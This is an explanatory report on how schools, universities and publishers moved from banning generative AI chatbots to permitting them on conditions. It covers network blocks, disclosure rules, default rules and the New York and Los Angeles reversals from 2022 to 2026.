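# From bans to conditional permission: generative AI policies in schools, universities and academic publishing

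## What a ban and a conditional permission consist of

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI that answers typed questions and instructions in ordinary prose and lets the user reply. OpenAI (2022) released it on 30 November 2022 and at first charged nothing for it. Within weeks, large school districts, some universities and some scientific publishers prohibited chatbots. Over the next two years, most of them replaced the prohibition with permission on conditions. In 2026, part of that change was reversed, most visibly in the schools of New York City and Los Angeles.

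"Ban" and "permission" each cover several different rules, and a student who breaks one of them may be well within another.

### Why plagiarism software missed it

Work written at home was the weak point of a ban. Before chatbots, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), teachers generally trusted the checking program Turnitin to catch students who handed in other people's writing, and just the warning that it would check their work deterred many of them. Stanford Teaching Commons' *Guidance on technology tools for academic integrity* explains that such software compares an essay with a database of existing texts and highlights similar passages. Turnitin calls its report text-matching software and warns that it can detect only similarity. A chatbot composes mostly new sentences, so the software has little to match.

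Early tests bore this out. Khalil and Er (2023), in *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, had ChatGPT write 500-word essays on 50 topics and ran half of them through Turnitin and half through iThenticate, a sister product. The average similarity score was 13.72 percent in Turnitin and 8.76 percent in iThenticate. Forty of the 50 essays scored 20 percent or less, which Khalil and Er considered acceptable. One essay, on the laws of physics, scored 64 percent, presumably because Newton's laws can be stated in only a few ways. In a harder test, Schwitzgebel and colleagues further trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and then checked its output for passages copied from those works. According to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), Turnitin found an overall overlap of 5 percent and flagged no passage as similar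 to Dennett's own text.

So a school that wanted chatbots out of its homework had to cut off access or write a rule.

### Kinds of ban

A network block stops a website from opening on an institution's devices and internet connection. When New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* noted that pupils could still reach the site on other devices or networks. A phone using mobile data or a family computer at home, for example, was unaffected. Schools could also ask the department for access if they planned to study the technology. *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?* (Ta and West, 2023) added that pupils could switch to other writing tools, since no district can keep up with the growing number of sites that run on generative AI. The block does not govern what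 pupils hand in, so a pupil who submits an essay that a chatbot wrote at home has not violated it, though she may have broken another rule.

A use prohibition applies to a student's work wherever and on whatever device they do it, including a family computer. The strictest of three model syllabus texts in the Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning at the GSD* bans ChatGPT, image generators and all similar tools at every stage of the work, including preliminary stages. Such a rule is hard to enforce because someone has to notice the breach, and text-matching software will rarely help.

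Many institutions at first wrote no separate AI rule and treated AI text as academic misconduct, like copying or paying someone else to write the essay. Treating it as misconduct adds a procedure and a penalty. Under Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology*, unauthorized use can lead to a lower grade, down to an F, and a referral to the university's disciplinary office. When a school starts to permit AI, its misconduct rules still cover any use outside the permission.

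Scientific journals can also refuse manuscripts that contain AI-written text, or refuse only to list a chatbot as an author. The narrower rule lets researchers use the tool as long as a person takes responsibility for the result.

Any of these bans can also be limited in time or in the people it covers. A moratorium is a ban for a fixed period, meant to leave time for study before a lasting policy. Los Angeles announced one in September 2026 that runs for the school year. Education Week (2026) reported that it applies to district-owned devices, so its reach is close to that of a network block, covering every pupil in the district but not their phones. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) describes New York's 2026 ban as covering "student-facing" generative AI, meaning tools that pupils use themselves, through eighth grade. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot that only teachers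 use, for instance to plan a lesson.

### The usual conditions of permission

Conditional permission allows generative AI if the user meets stated requirements. Six of them recur, and they protect different people.

Authorization means that someone with the authority to approve the use has done so, usually beforehand. Requiring it helps an exercise measure what the teacher intended. Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026), from a private university in New York, gives students the reason that they may miss out on learning when AI does their work for them. Stanford Law School requires students to get written authorization from the instructor before using the tool.

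Disclosure, which universities often call acknowledgment, is a statement of which tool the student or author used and for what. It is meant to show the reader how much of the work is the writer's own. Yeshiva's sample form has four lines: the tool, the purpose, the place in the work where it was used, and a confirmation that the student has reviewed the result and takes responsibility for it.

Disclosing AI use does not necessarily make it permitted. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, wrote 15 short cases of student AI use and judged each one under the published rules of 20 Australian universities. Disclosure made no difference to the verdict at 14 of the universities when a student kept an AI-drafted paragraph in an essay, and at 16 when AI wrote the whole first draft. In most places, the rules either settled whether the student could use AI in that way or left it unsettled,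 regardless of disclosure.

The duty to check facts exists because chatbots make things up. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, it listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" among the chatbot's limitations, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) still require users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it. Invented references are the typical failure in academic work. Stanford Law School presumes that a student used generative AI if a paper cites sources that do not exist.

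Accountability is the rule that the person who submits the work answers for all of it, including errors the AI made. It is separate from the duty to check the AI's output, because it settles who bears the consequences when a student checks badly. Even the most permissive of Harvard's three design-school texts, which encourages AI for all assignments, leaves final responsibility with the student.

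Data protection rules cover people who have not agreed to an AI tool's terms. OpenAI's terms let it use what individuals type into ChatGPT to develop its services, although users can opt out of having their input used to train its models. A lecturer who pastes in a student's essay for feedback gives OpenAI the student's writing, and perhaps their name and grade. Yeshiva therefore forbids staff to put student work or grades into consumer AI tools. Its students may not upload slides or exam questions to outside AI systems without the instructor's permission. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI In Education Model Policy*, written for schools, requires suppliers to comply with state and federal data-protection law.

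The last condition is a minimum age, which protects children and gives their parents a say. OpenAI's terms for individual users set the minimum at 13 and require permission from a parent or guardian for users under 18. A teacher who sets ChatGPT homework for fifteen-year-olds on ordinary accounts therefore needs consent from their parents or guardians. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, recommended a minimum age of 13 for classroom use in its 2023 guidance, according to GCED Clearinghouse.

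### Who decides, and what applies when nobody has

In American public education, decisions about AI can be made at several levels. A state can require school districts to decide, as Ohio did when the Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required every district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026 and let districts use the state's model. A state can also set a condition itself. Saunders (2026) reported in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* that in September 2026 Florida's Board of Education required parents to opt in before public and charter school pupils interact directly with AI teaching tools. More often, states only give advice. Altavena (2026) found in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* that most had published guidance but few included concrete strategies against cheating, which left that part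 to teachers.

In practice, the school district, the local authority that runs the schools, usually decides their AI policy. Ta and West observed in 2023 that districts were making one decision for all their schools, while colleges and universities largely left the matter to their teaching staff. Under this second arrangement, called instructor discretion, each teacher decides whether students may use AI in a course or for a single task. The institution supplies the policy wording and the disciplinary procedures. Harvard's design school, for example, offers its instructors a restrictive, an encouraging and a mixed text to choose from or rewrite. For scholarly articles, the journal or its publisher decides, whatever the author's university allows.

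When AI rules are left to instructors' discretion, instructors often say nothing. A default rule sets what applies in that case, and without one students have to guess. TechTarget quotes Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physics professor, as saying that the effort to make colleagues in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences state a clear AI policy to their students had "essentially failed".

Poudyal distinguishes permission-gated systems, which prohibit AI use when no rule is stated, from disclosure-based systems, which in that case allow it within limits if the student acknowledges it. Yeshiva is firmly permission-gated, since students may not use AI on an assignment with no written AI level. Stanford took a different approach in February 2023. When an instructor has not ruled on AI use, it is treated by default as "assistance from another person" (Stanford University, 2025), so the student has to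 consider whether a friend would have been allowed to give the same help.

Both a ban and a conditional permission can be clear. Problems arise when a policy delegates the decision without setting a default rule. Poudyal's comparison of Curtin University and RMIT University is the best evidence for this. Neither university mentioned generative AI in its binding rules. Curtin's guidance told students that they needed written permission, and only one of the 15 cases remained undecidable. RMIT's guidance sent students to their course requirements, with no fallback if the course had none, and ten of the 15 cases remained undecidable.

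### One essay under four rules

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to outline an essay, writes every sentence herself, and then has the chatbot correct the grammar of the finished text.

A network block does not stop a student from using an AI tool to outline her essay at home or on her phone's own connection. On a school laptop, the tool's page does not open, so she has to do without its outline. The block does not determine whether her essay is honest work.

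If the instructor has said nothing, she has committed two breaches under a misconduct default such as Yeshiva's. Outlining with AI counts as AI use even though none of the outline's wording appears in the final text, and so does having a chatbot correct her writing. Admitting both in a footnote would not help her. Yeshiva would not count the correction as a breach if she had used only the grammar underlining built into her word processor.

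Other defaults treat her two steps differently. Stanford Law School lets students use AI to develop their own ideas when the instructor is silent, so she could arguably use it for the outline, though she would have to credit any idea she took from it. She would need written authorization in advance to correct the grammar, because that revises submitted text. Yeshiva ranks the two steps in the opposite order, with grammar correction as the mildest level of use an instructor can grant and outlining one level higher. Stanford is protecting the submitted text, while Yeshiva is protecting the thinking that comes before it.

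The outline is generally the harder step to judge. When Poudyal tested an AI outline that the student disclosed, he found no supportable answer in the rules at 11 of the 20 universities. That count may be somewhat high, because a second person who independently judged a quarter of the 300 combinations agreed with Poudyal on only 57 percent of them, and in ten cases found conditional permission where Poudyal found no answer. When the task explicitly banned AI, the same disclosed outline was clearly prohibited at all 20 universities.

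If the instructor permits AI use with disclosure, the matching level at Yeshiva is UG 2, which allows brainstorming and outlining as well as the grammar correction allowed at the level below. The student may use a chatbot for all of these if she hands in a statement naming the tool and what she used it for. If she omits the statement, she commits misconduct, even though the uses themselves were allowed. The permission to correct language covers grammar, spelling and vocabulary, but a chatbot asked to fix these may well recast whole sentences. If she accepts those changes, the AI has rewritten her essay, which neither level allows. She can only tell whether this has happened by comparing the two versions line by line.

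Under an unrestricted rule, both steps are allowed and she doesn't have to declare them, though she is still responsible for errors in the essay, such as a wrong date. Such a rule is rare. None of Poudyal's 300 combinations of case and university amounted to direct, unconditional permission, though Poudyal deliberately set a high threshold for that. Harvard's design school encourages AI use but still requires students to acknowledge and cite what they used. Even if her university required no disclosure, OpenAI's terms would forbid her to present the chatbot's outline as human work.

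## The first bans, December 2022 to spring 2023

### School districts and their web filters

In most of the first bans, American school districts blocked ChatGPT with the tools they already had for keeping pupils off websites. The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the country, blocked it on all its networks and devices in December 2022, within about a month of its release. The district wanted to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*.

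New York City, the largest district, confirmed its own block on 3 January 2023, and lists of bans usually give that date. According to GovTech's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*, the department had already blocked the site in December, after schools asked it to. Ta and West call New York the first school system to block ChatGPT, but both blocks began in December, so the order is hard to establish.

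The New York City school district blocked ChatGPT with a web filter, software that checks each page a device requests and refuses those on a list. Klein (2023), in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*, reported that the district put ChatGPT on a list of restricted sites that also included YouTube, Netflix and the game platform Roblox. Schools could request temporary access, as could individual pupils and staff. A TechCrunch article reprinted by Machine Learning Times therefore called the measure "not a ban per se".

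The department gave safety, accuracy and harm to learning as its reasons. Its spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, explained only the last, saying that ChatGPT might supply quick answers but "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". On safety, Chalkbeat noted that the program sometimes produced offensive language. The concern about accuracy was consistent with a December message, quoted by Fortune (2023), in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". Lyle did not mention cheating in her statement, although press reports commonly gave it as the motive.

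Seattle did cite cheating as a reason for its ban. District spokesman Tim Robinson told GeekWire that Seattle had blocked ChatGPT on all school devices in December because the district "requires original thought and work from students". It also blocked six other sites that produce or reword text, including Rytr, Jasper and WordAI, according to the magazine District Administration. Robinson later told K-12 Dive that the block applied to devices issued to students and that teachers could use ChatGPT in their lessons. If so, Seattle's ban applied only to students from early on and was narrower than the headlines suggested.

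Some districts blocked ChatGPT without adopting a policy on AI. Baltimore County, in Maryland, told Chalkbeat that it had blocked the site on student devices and browsers but "has not created or changed policy as a result of ChatGPT". In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, the filter blocked ChatGPT automatically, the district's chief technology officer, Candace Salmon-Hosey, said in Axios' *Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools devices don’t allow access to ChatGPT, but should they?* (2023). Every pupil there has a district iPad or Chromebook, and older pupils tend to take theirs home, so a block on the device can also apply outside school. Salmon-Hosey said that smaller North Carolina districts were mostly leaving the chatbot open, while larger ones, with more devices to manage, relied more on filters and were "more locked down". She also remembered school systems banning YouTube entirely when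 it was new because they had no means of filtering it.

Around Washington, D.C., child protection was also a reason for restricting ChatGPT. Montgomery County, Maryland, blocked it on 3 January and began writing guidance for teachers. Fairfax County, Virginia, cited the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that ties internet subsidies for schools to filtering. According to WTOP's *DC region schools ban AI tool ChatGPT* (2023), the county said nobody had yet fully assessed whether the technology was suitable for minors. Austin, Texas, cited both child safety and academic integrity, according to Ta and West.

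Smaller districts also imposed bans over the winter, often with less explanation. PACE, a California education policy centre, places Oakland's ban in the same winter as those of Los Angeles and New York. In Edutopia's *How Districts Are Navigating the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Danny Robertozzi, superintendent of schools in Clifton, New Jersey, recalled thinking, "This will be the end of education as we know it." Walla Walla, in Washington State, blocked the chatbot to "get out ahead of it" but did not plan to keep the block, according to *How districts are responding to AI*, by the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research centre at Arizona State University.

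### How common the bans were

The bans got a lot of attention, but few districts imposed them. BestColleges' *These Schools and Colleges Have Banned Chat GPT and Similar AI Tools* (2023) listed 18 American districts in 12 states as of 27 March 2023. The list is incomplete, omitting Austin and Walla Walla, but the country has roughly 13,000 districts. In January, Chicago, Philadelphia and Jefferson County, Kentucky, had not blocked ChatGPT, and Jefferson County told Chalkbeat that nobody had raised a concern about it. CRPE searched district announcements and press coverage from autumn 2022 to summer 2023 and found that most districts had taken no districtwide position.

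Surveys from early 2023 give only limited evidence of how common bans were. BestColleges found that a third of American college students reported a ban on AI tools by their instructors, syllabuses, course materials or honor code. Because a student could answer yes on the basis of one instructor's rule, the figure is weak evidence of how many colleges had a ban. Axios' *Teachers and students warm up to ChatGPT* (2023) reports a poll of 1,000 schoolteachers and 1,000 students aged 12 to 17, conducted between 2 and 7 February. Its headline result, that 51 percent of the teachers had already tried ChatGPT, concerns use rather than bans.

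The best direct count of bans is an Education Week (2024) survey of 924 teachers and school and district leaders, conducted between 30 November and 6 December 2023. It found that 73 percent said their district did not prohibit generative AI tools, 20 percent said it barred only students, and 7 percent said it barred teachers as well. New York had lifted its block by then, so the share reporting a ban may have been higher in the spring. Because the survey counted educators rather than districts, a ban in a very large district affects the result more than a ban in a small one.

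### The first university bans

Universities can also filter their own networks, but students do much of their work elsewhere, and the first universities to act banned the use of AI tools. Sciences Po, a Paris university known for political science, was the first in France to do so. Its provost, Sergei Guriev, wrote to students on 25 January 2023, and two days later news agencies reported a ban on ChatGPT and all other AI-based tools.

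Sciences Po's rule was milder than the reports suggested. Euronews (2023), carrying a Reuters story, gave the wording as "Without transparent referencing, students are forbidden to use the software" for written work or presentations, except for specific course purposes under supervision. Read literally, this prohibits only unacknowledged use, so a student who cited ChatGPT had not broken the rule. The exception is unclear. It may have released supervised classes from the duty to cite, or Guriev may have meant that students could use AI only in those classes and had to cite it there. On the first reading, Sciences Po had a disclosure rule from the start, although it was called a ban.

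French universities had reason to act quickly. Le Figaro's *Le monde éducatif cherche la parade contre ChatGPT* (2023) reported that about twenty students in Strasbourg had to resit a multiple-choice exam after using ChatGPT when they took it remotely. The newspaper also interviewed a third-year law student in Paris who used to spend up to four hours planning an essay and now needed a few minutes. He admitted that he was working less.

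The University of Hong Kong went further on 17 February. *About ChatGPT*, a message to staff and students from Ian Holliday, the vice-president for teaching and learning, prohibited ChatGPT and every other AI-based tool for all classroom, coursework and assessment tasks. Holliday called the rule an interim measure while the university debated a lasting policy. Only an instructor could grant an exemption, and only in writing. A teacher who suspected a breach could discuss the work with the student or set an extra oral or in-hall examination, which was sensible because plagiarism software was likely to find nothing.

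Holliday used the university's existing offence of plagiarism to punish breaches of the ban. The rules defined plagiarism as passing off "another person's work", so his notice declared that a chatbot counted as another person for this purpose. Stanford also treated a chatbot as another person that month, but as one giving help, which an instructor may well allow. The Hong Kong notice treated it as a person whose work the student had taken, which no instructor allows without acknowledgment. The ban went further than the definition of plagiarism, because it also covered use that a student acknowledged.

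Other universities in the city had so far only warned their students, according to the South China Morning Post. Mok, in *Hong Kong’s Baptist University bans students from using ChatGPT for class work*, reported a second ban a week later. It was unclear from the first day how the University of Hong Kong would enforce its ban. Chow, in *Universities afraid to embrace ChatGPT have missed the point of education*, describes asking a professor there and not getting a clear answer. The university dropped the ban on 3 August 2023, less than six months after imposing it. Holliday then said of ChatGPT, in RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023), "We know it's the future. We knew that back in February."

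In Britain, the word "ban" covered even looser restrictions. Herman, a student journalist at the University of Birmingham, reported that eight of the 24 universities in the Russell Group, an association of research universities, had banned ChatGPT, including Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford had told its students that it would not permit AI tools in assessed work "until further notice". Cambridge was restating its existing rules. A spokesperson said that text from ChatGPT is not a student's own original work, so submitting it would be academic misconduct, and Baron's *Cambridge, other top universities ban use of ChatGPT* reported this as a ban. Meanwhile, Bhaskar Vira, Cambridge's pro-vice-chancellor responsible for education, told the student newspaper Varsity that he did not think New York's ban "sensible", because people were going to use these tools. The two positions are compatible, because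 Cambridge objected to students submitting machine-written text but did not want to stop them from using such tools. Even Oxford, while warning in February that unauthorised use was a serious disciplinary offence, praised what AI could do for teaching, according to GB News' *Oxford Uni students told to use AI for essay writing*.

RV University in Bengaluru, India, tried a more practical form of enforcement. Sanjay Chitnis, dean of its school of computer science and engineering, forbade students to use ChatGPT for assessed work and announced random checks. Students who could not reproduce their results would face discipline, according to TechStory. The checks would test whether students could do the work, which is arguably what the university wanted to know. On 24 March 2023 the same school invited students to a two-hour session on ChatGPT's architecture (RV University, *Deep Dive into ChatGPT*,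 2023).

### The case for a ban that winter

Holliday's notice contains the best argument for a ban at that moment, which is about timing. His university was in the middle of a semester, with courses and assessments taking place every week and "little room for manoeuvre". Lecturers had set those assessments before they had heard of ChatGPT and could not redesign them in a fortnight. If they did nothing, that term's marks would reflect an unknown mixture of students' work and software output.

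Schools had the same problem and less room to adapt. Ta and West cite a national survey in which 72 percent of teachers had received no guidance on generative AI, and a UNESCO survey in which fewer than one school in ten had any. Alternatives to blocking also took time. Daniel McMahon, principal of DeMatha Catholic High School in Maryland, told WTOP in January that some of his teachers planned to replace written work with oral exams, but not until the end of the school year, and he expected the change to be "a little bit complicated". A district could impose a block immediately and remove it just as quickly.

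The legal reasons for keeping pupils off ChatGPT were firmer than the educational ones. OpenAI's terms set age limits, and New York State requires technology companies to sign agreements on liability for pupils' data before schools give pupils access. Baldwinsville, a district of 6,000 students in the centre of the state, had never wanted a ban. It trained its staff early, and by autumn 2023 it gave every eighth and ninth grader an introductory lesson on generative AI. Yet its librarian Lindsay Cesari told Edutopia that the district had failed to get contracts signed with companies such as OpenAI, "so we can't legally allow our students to use school devices" for ChatGPT.

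The calendar argument justifies a short ban, but it gets weaker every month because it depends on the institution using the time to write a policy and train its teachers. It is also a much better reason for a rule about graded work than for a filter.

### What critics said at the time

Nearly all critics first objected that a network block does not reach phones or home computers. Klein (2023), in *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*, quoted Joseph South of the International Society for Technology in Education, who said that students "have been getting around barriers to cheating forever". At DeMatha, which had blocked ChatGPT on its Chromebooks, a pupil in class put his phone on the chair next to him and typed the chatbot's answers into the computer.

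A filter does very little to stop cheating on homework, the reason Seattle and Los Angeles gave for their blocks. It addresses New York's worry about safety better, because a district is particularly responsible for what its own network shows to children, whatever they look at elsewhere.

Mary Beth Hertz, a teacher in Philadelphia, compared blocking one tool after another to "playing whack-a-mole" in the same article. Seattle was already blocking six other sites. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, whose argument GeekWire summarised, proposed treating ChatGPT like a calculator, which teachers allow for some assignments and not others. He advised teachers to assume that any student they were not watching in person, with devices put away, was probably using it. If so, forbidding its use for homework is nearly as ineffective as blocking it, and only supervised work can count toward a grade.

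Hertz also objected that a school block affects pupils unequally. It mainly cuts off those who cannot use ChatGPT elsewhere, and they are more likely to come from families that cannot afford devices or an internet connection. This is a good objection if access to a chatbot helps pupils learn. If New York was right that the tool gives answers without building skills, the pupils without access were better off. ChatGPT was five weeks old, and neither side had classroom data to settle the point.

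The objection to the bans with the most concrete evidence was that the chatbot was useful to teachers. Adam Stevens, who taught history at Brooklyn Tech, told Chalkbeat that a class could take the chatbot's answer to an essay question as a baseline and improve on it together. He thought the tool threatened only teaching that rewards pupils for collecting points on a marking scheme. Hertz suggested that students hand in the chatbot's essay along with their own improved version. Catharyn Shelton, an education researcher at Northern Arizona University, wanted pupils to ask for a love letter and check whether the program defaulted to a partner of the opposite sex. A teacher at DeMatha had already used it to write ten quiz questions on the first chapter of a novel.

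Seattle's exemption for teachers met part of this objection, but the chatbot was still blocked for pupils. New York's filter applied to both teachers and pupils, and anyone who wanted to try such a lesson on the department's network had to ask for access. Teachers at a middle school in Queens still used ChatGPT to have pupils debate the ethics of AI and check the accuracy of its answers. The city's schools chancellor, David Banks, and his team had seen their work by the time he dropped the ban in May 2023.

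## How American school districts lifted their bans, 2023 to 2026

### New York gives up its block

Banks (2023) made New York's change of mind public on 18 May 2023 in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, an essay on the education news site Chalkbeat. He admitted that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for pupils and teachers.

He conceded less than the headlines suggested. He still thought the initial caution was justified, and he pointed out that staff had been able to use ChatGPT all along if their school asked for access. He mostly regretted the signal the block sent, writing that it had conveyed fear and had set off more than 1,000 news articles since January.

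Banks's main reason for the change was that pupils would need to understand generative AI in their working lives. He had also found that some teachers were ahead of his department. At the Queens middle school where pupils debated the ethics of AI, staff were trying ChatGPT for grading and personalised lesson plans. Leigh Ann DeLyser of CSforAll, a non-profit organisation that promotes computer science teaching, told Klein that this had given the school system's leaders confidence to support less technically minded teachers too. But the school's teachers had chosen to experiment, so their experience was limited evidence about teachers who had not. Banks also did not address the objection his spokeswoman had raised in January, that quick answers do not build critical thinking.

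He promised a toolkit for lessons about AI, examples of successful use, and a repository where schools could share what they learned, but he did not promise rules. He did not say in the essay whether pupils were allowed to use a chatbot for homework, and the department did not answer Klein's question about whether it would keep restricting ChatGPT in some form.

The rules were to come from an AI Policy Lab, which the department announced on 4 October 2023. Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that New York would run the lab with InnovateEDU, a non-profit, as the hub of a network of roughly 15 districts. Any district could use the lab's materials, such as sample letters to parents. The agenda included privacy, lesson planning and the ethics of letting pupils use ChatGPT for assignments. Erin Mote, InnovateEDU's executive director, said the lab would ask "under what conditions could AI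 use be safe, accountable, fair, and efficacious?"

A year later, New York City teachers still had no concrete guidance on AI, according to Chalkbeat's *Some NYC teachers experiment with AI-powered tools, while Education Department develops guidelines* (2024). James Randle, who teaches social studies at a Queens high school, had found an AI lesson planner and an AI essay grader on his own. In December 2024, the Education Department was about to seek approval for a $1.9 million contract for an AI reading tutor. Comptroller Brad Lander, the city's financial watchdog, objected that the department had neither studied whether AI worked nor set a policy for using it in classrooms (NYC Comptroller, 2024). The department had already spent at least $1.4 million with the same company over two years, according to city records cited in Chalkbeat's *Financial watchdog urges NYC schools to withdraw $1.9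 million proposal* (2024).

By spring 2025, New York City had still given its schools no formal guidance on AI, and staff at East Side Community School in Manhattan were holding several meetings a week with pupils they suspected of misusing it. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy* (2026) reports that some schools wrote their own rules, some banned AI and some never formally discussed it. The city's education department released preliminary guidelines in March 2026, nearly three years after the block ended, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*. They sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red and left most decisions about pupils to individual teachers. Parents and teachers protested, the department paused the guidelines, and in September 2026 the city barred younger pupils from generative AI.

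### Los Angeles: written conditions and a failed chatbot

Los Angeles had rules much sooner. In August 2023 its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told Singer he wanted to relax the block because children with their own devices and an unfiltered connection at home were already benefiting from chatbots, while "students who depend on district devices and connectivity are restricted" (Singer, 2023, *Despite cheating fears, Walla Walla Public Schools in US repeal ChatGPT bans*). The district was working on a more permissive policy.

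The conditions appeared on 9 October 2023 in LAUSD's *Responsible Use Policy (RUP) for District Computer and Network Systems* (2023), a form that a pupil, a parent and a teacher sign before the pupil goes online. The pupil agrees not to use AI tools if under 13, not to enter anyone's personal information in a prompt, and not to use a phone's data plan to bypass the filter at school. The pupil also agrees to cite AI like any other source and to use only software the district has authorised. The policy covers district laptops even when pupils take them home, and private devices when they connect to the district's network. Pupils who break the rules can lose access and face suspension, expulsion or criminal prosecution. On paper, the policy goes well beyond a web filter, but it still largely doesn't cover a family computer on a home connection.

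In April 2024 the district added guidelines for teachers and pupils. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the district would screen tools for data privacy and teachers would get parental consent for specific apps. It suggests that the age limit of 13 and the signed policy were added later, but both were already in the 2023 form. The conditions changed little for almost three years. An agreement between the district and the teachers' union (UTLA, 2025), in force until June 2028, describes generative AI as a tool for educators to improve lesson planning and delivery. Just before the September 2026 moratorium, pupils of 13 and over could still use AI at their teacher's direction once they had completed a lesson on "digital citizenship" (Dale, *How will LAUSD students use AI?*).

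The district's own chatbot was much less successful than its rules. Carvalho launched "Ed" on 20 March 2024. Langreo (2024) described it as a "personal assistant" that would tell pupils and parents about grades, attendance and upcoming tests and suggest study resources. "We know it will succeed," Carvalho said at the launch, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024). Ed answered only questions it recognised and might reply to others with "Ask your teacher". On 14 June AllHere, the start-up that had built Ed, furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off the same day. The district had paid about $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). It would not answer The Markup's questions about how well Ed had performed.

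A former AllHere engineer, Chris Whiteley, alleged that Ed had shared pupils' personal information with other companies unnecessarily and had processed seven of every eight requests on servers abroad. He said he had warned district officials and got no reply. A district official told the Los Angeles Times that such conduct would violate the contract. If Whiteley is right, the district's own product did what every pupil had promised in writing not to do. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and in November prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026 in connection with the contract. He denied wrongdoing, had not been charged by then, and resigned in June.

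The collapse is evidence about the risks of buying software from a young company. Ed did not last long enough for anyone to find out whether a chatbot helps pupils. But the collapse casts doubt on the condition Los Angeles relied on most, "vetted tools only". That condition protects pupils only if the district is good at vetting, and officials said they had no sign of trouble at AllHere until the day it all but closed.

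### Smaller districts, and one that kept its block

Danny Robertozzi, the superintendent in Clifton, New Jersey, had feared "the end of education as we know it", but he changed his mind within months. By spring 2023 teachers and pupils were pressing him for access to AI tools, and he began to wonder whether he was doing them a disservice. Clifton then opened a handful of tools to teachers for limited use. Pupils, who still had no access that autumn, were to follow once the district better understood the risks of cheating, data leaks and copyright claims. Janina Kusielewicz, the assistant superintendent, told Edutopia that the district wanted to be "open, yet vigilant".

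The Walla Walla school district, which has 5,500 pupils, blocked ChatGPT on school devices in February 2023. In April it set up a committee of teachers to learn the tool and work on policy, and in August about 100 educators attended a day-long workshop on chatbots. Wade Smith, the superintendent, told Singer that hiding under the sheets and hoping AI would go away was "simply not reality".

Milwaukee still had its block in August 2023, when Singer was writing, so the reversals were neither universal nor simultaneous.

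### How good the reasons were

Superintendents across the country gave much the same reasons for opening up, and some of these were a good deal better than others.

The argument for lifting the bans with the most support was that nobody could enforce a block. Karli Hart, who teaches English at Walla Walla High School, told Whitman Wire, a student newspaper, that she had caught pupils using ChatGPT even during the ban. But lifting a block on the school network doesn't affect homework either, because pupils have the same access at home as before. Clifton responded to cheating by having pupils do more of their writing in class, which a district can do with or without a block. So the failure of enforcement is a reason to change assignments, but only a weak reason to bring chatbots into lessons.

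Mary Beth Hertz, a Philadelphia teacher, had made Carvalho's point about unequal access in January, and in August there was still hardly any evidence that pupils with chatbots at home were learning more. Catherine Truitt, North Carolina's superintendent of public instruction, made a more careful version of the argument in *Does Your District Ban ChatGPT?* (Klein, 2024). She worried that children who learned to use AI neither at school nor from their parents would miss out on career preparation. That argument calls for teaching as well as access. It also fits poorly with the parental consent that districts such as Los Angeles and Houston later required for some uses, because children whose parents never return the form remain excluded from those uses, and they may well be the children Truitt had in mind.

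Nearly everyone mentioned future jobs. Jerry Almendarez, superintendent in Santa Ana, California, wanted his pupils to be able to compete for them "across the country and around the globe". It was reasonable to expect AI at work, but that does not mean a child needs a chatbot at school. The Baldwinsville district in New York could not legally let pupils use ChatGPT on its devices, but its social studies teachers still discussed with every eighth and ninth grader which uses of AI are honest and how to cite them. Each classroom had a poster with a scale from 1, for work done without AI, through 3, for writing up an outline made by AI, to 6, for pasting in the assignment and handing in the answer. The jobs argument is also much stronger for a seventeen-year-old than for a ten-year-old.

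The remaining reason was that teachers found the tools useful. Peninsula, a district in Washington State, listed the routine jobs it hoped AI would shorten, such as unit outlines, sample word problems and assignment directions. But demand was uneven. In Education Week's late 2023 survey, 59 percent of the educators were not using AI tools, and 37 percent had never used them and did not plan to start. The most common explanation among teachers, given by 46 percent, was that they had more important things to do. The tools' usefulness to teachers justifies giving teachers access, which is as far as Clifton went, but it doesn't justify giving pupils access.

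### How many districts had anything to lift

Nearly three-quarters of the educators in that late-2023 survey said their district did not prohibit generative AI. Most of those districts probably never had a ban, so the figure is not a count of districts that lifted one. CRPE had found that most districts took no districtwide position in the first school year after ChatGPT's release, and a teacher in such a district would report no prohibition. In 2023 Keith Krueger, who heads an association of school technology officials, asked a group of Californian district leaders whether they had AI policies, and few raised their hands. When he asked who was considering one, nearly everybody did.

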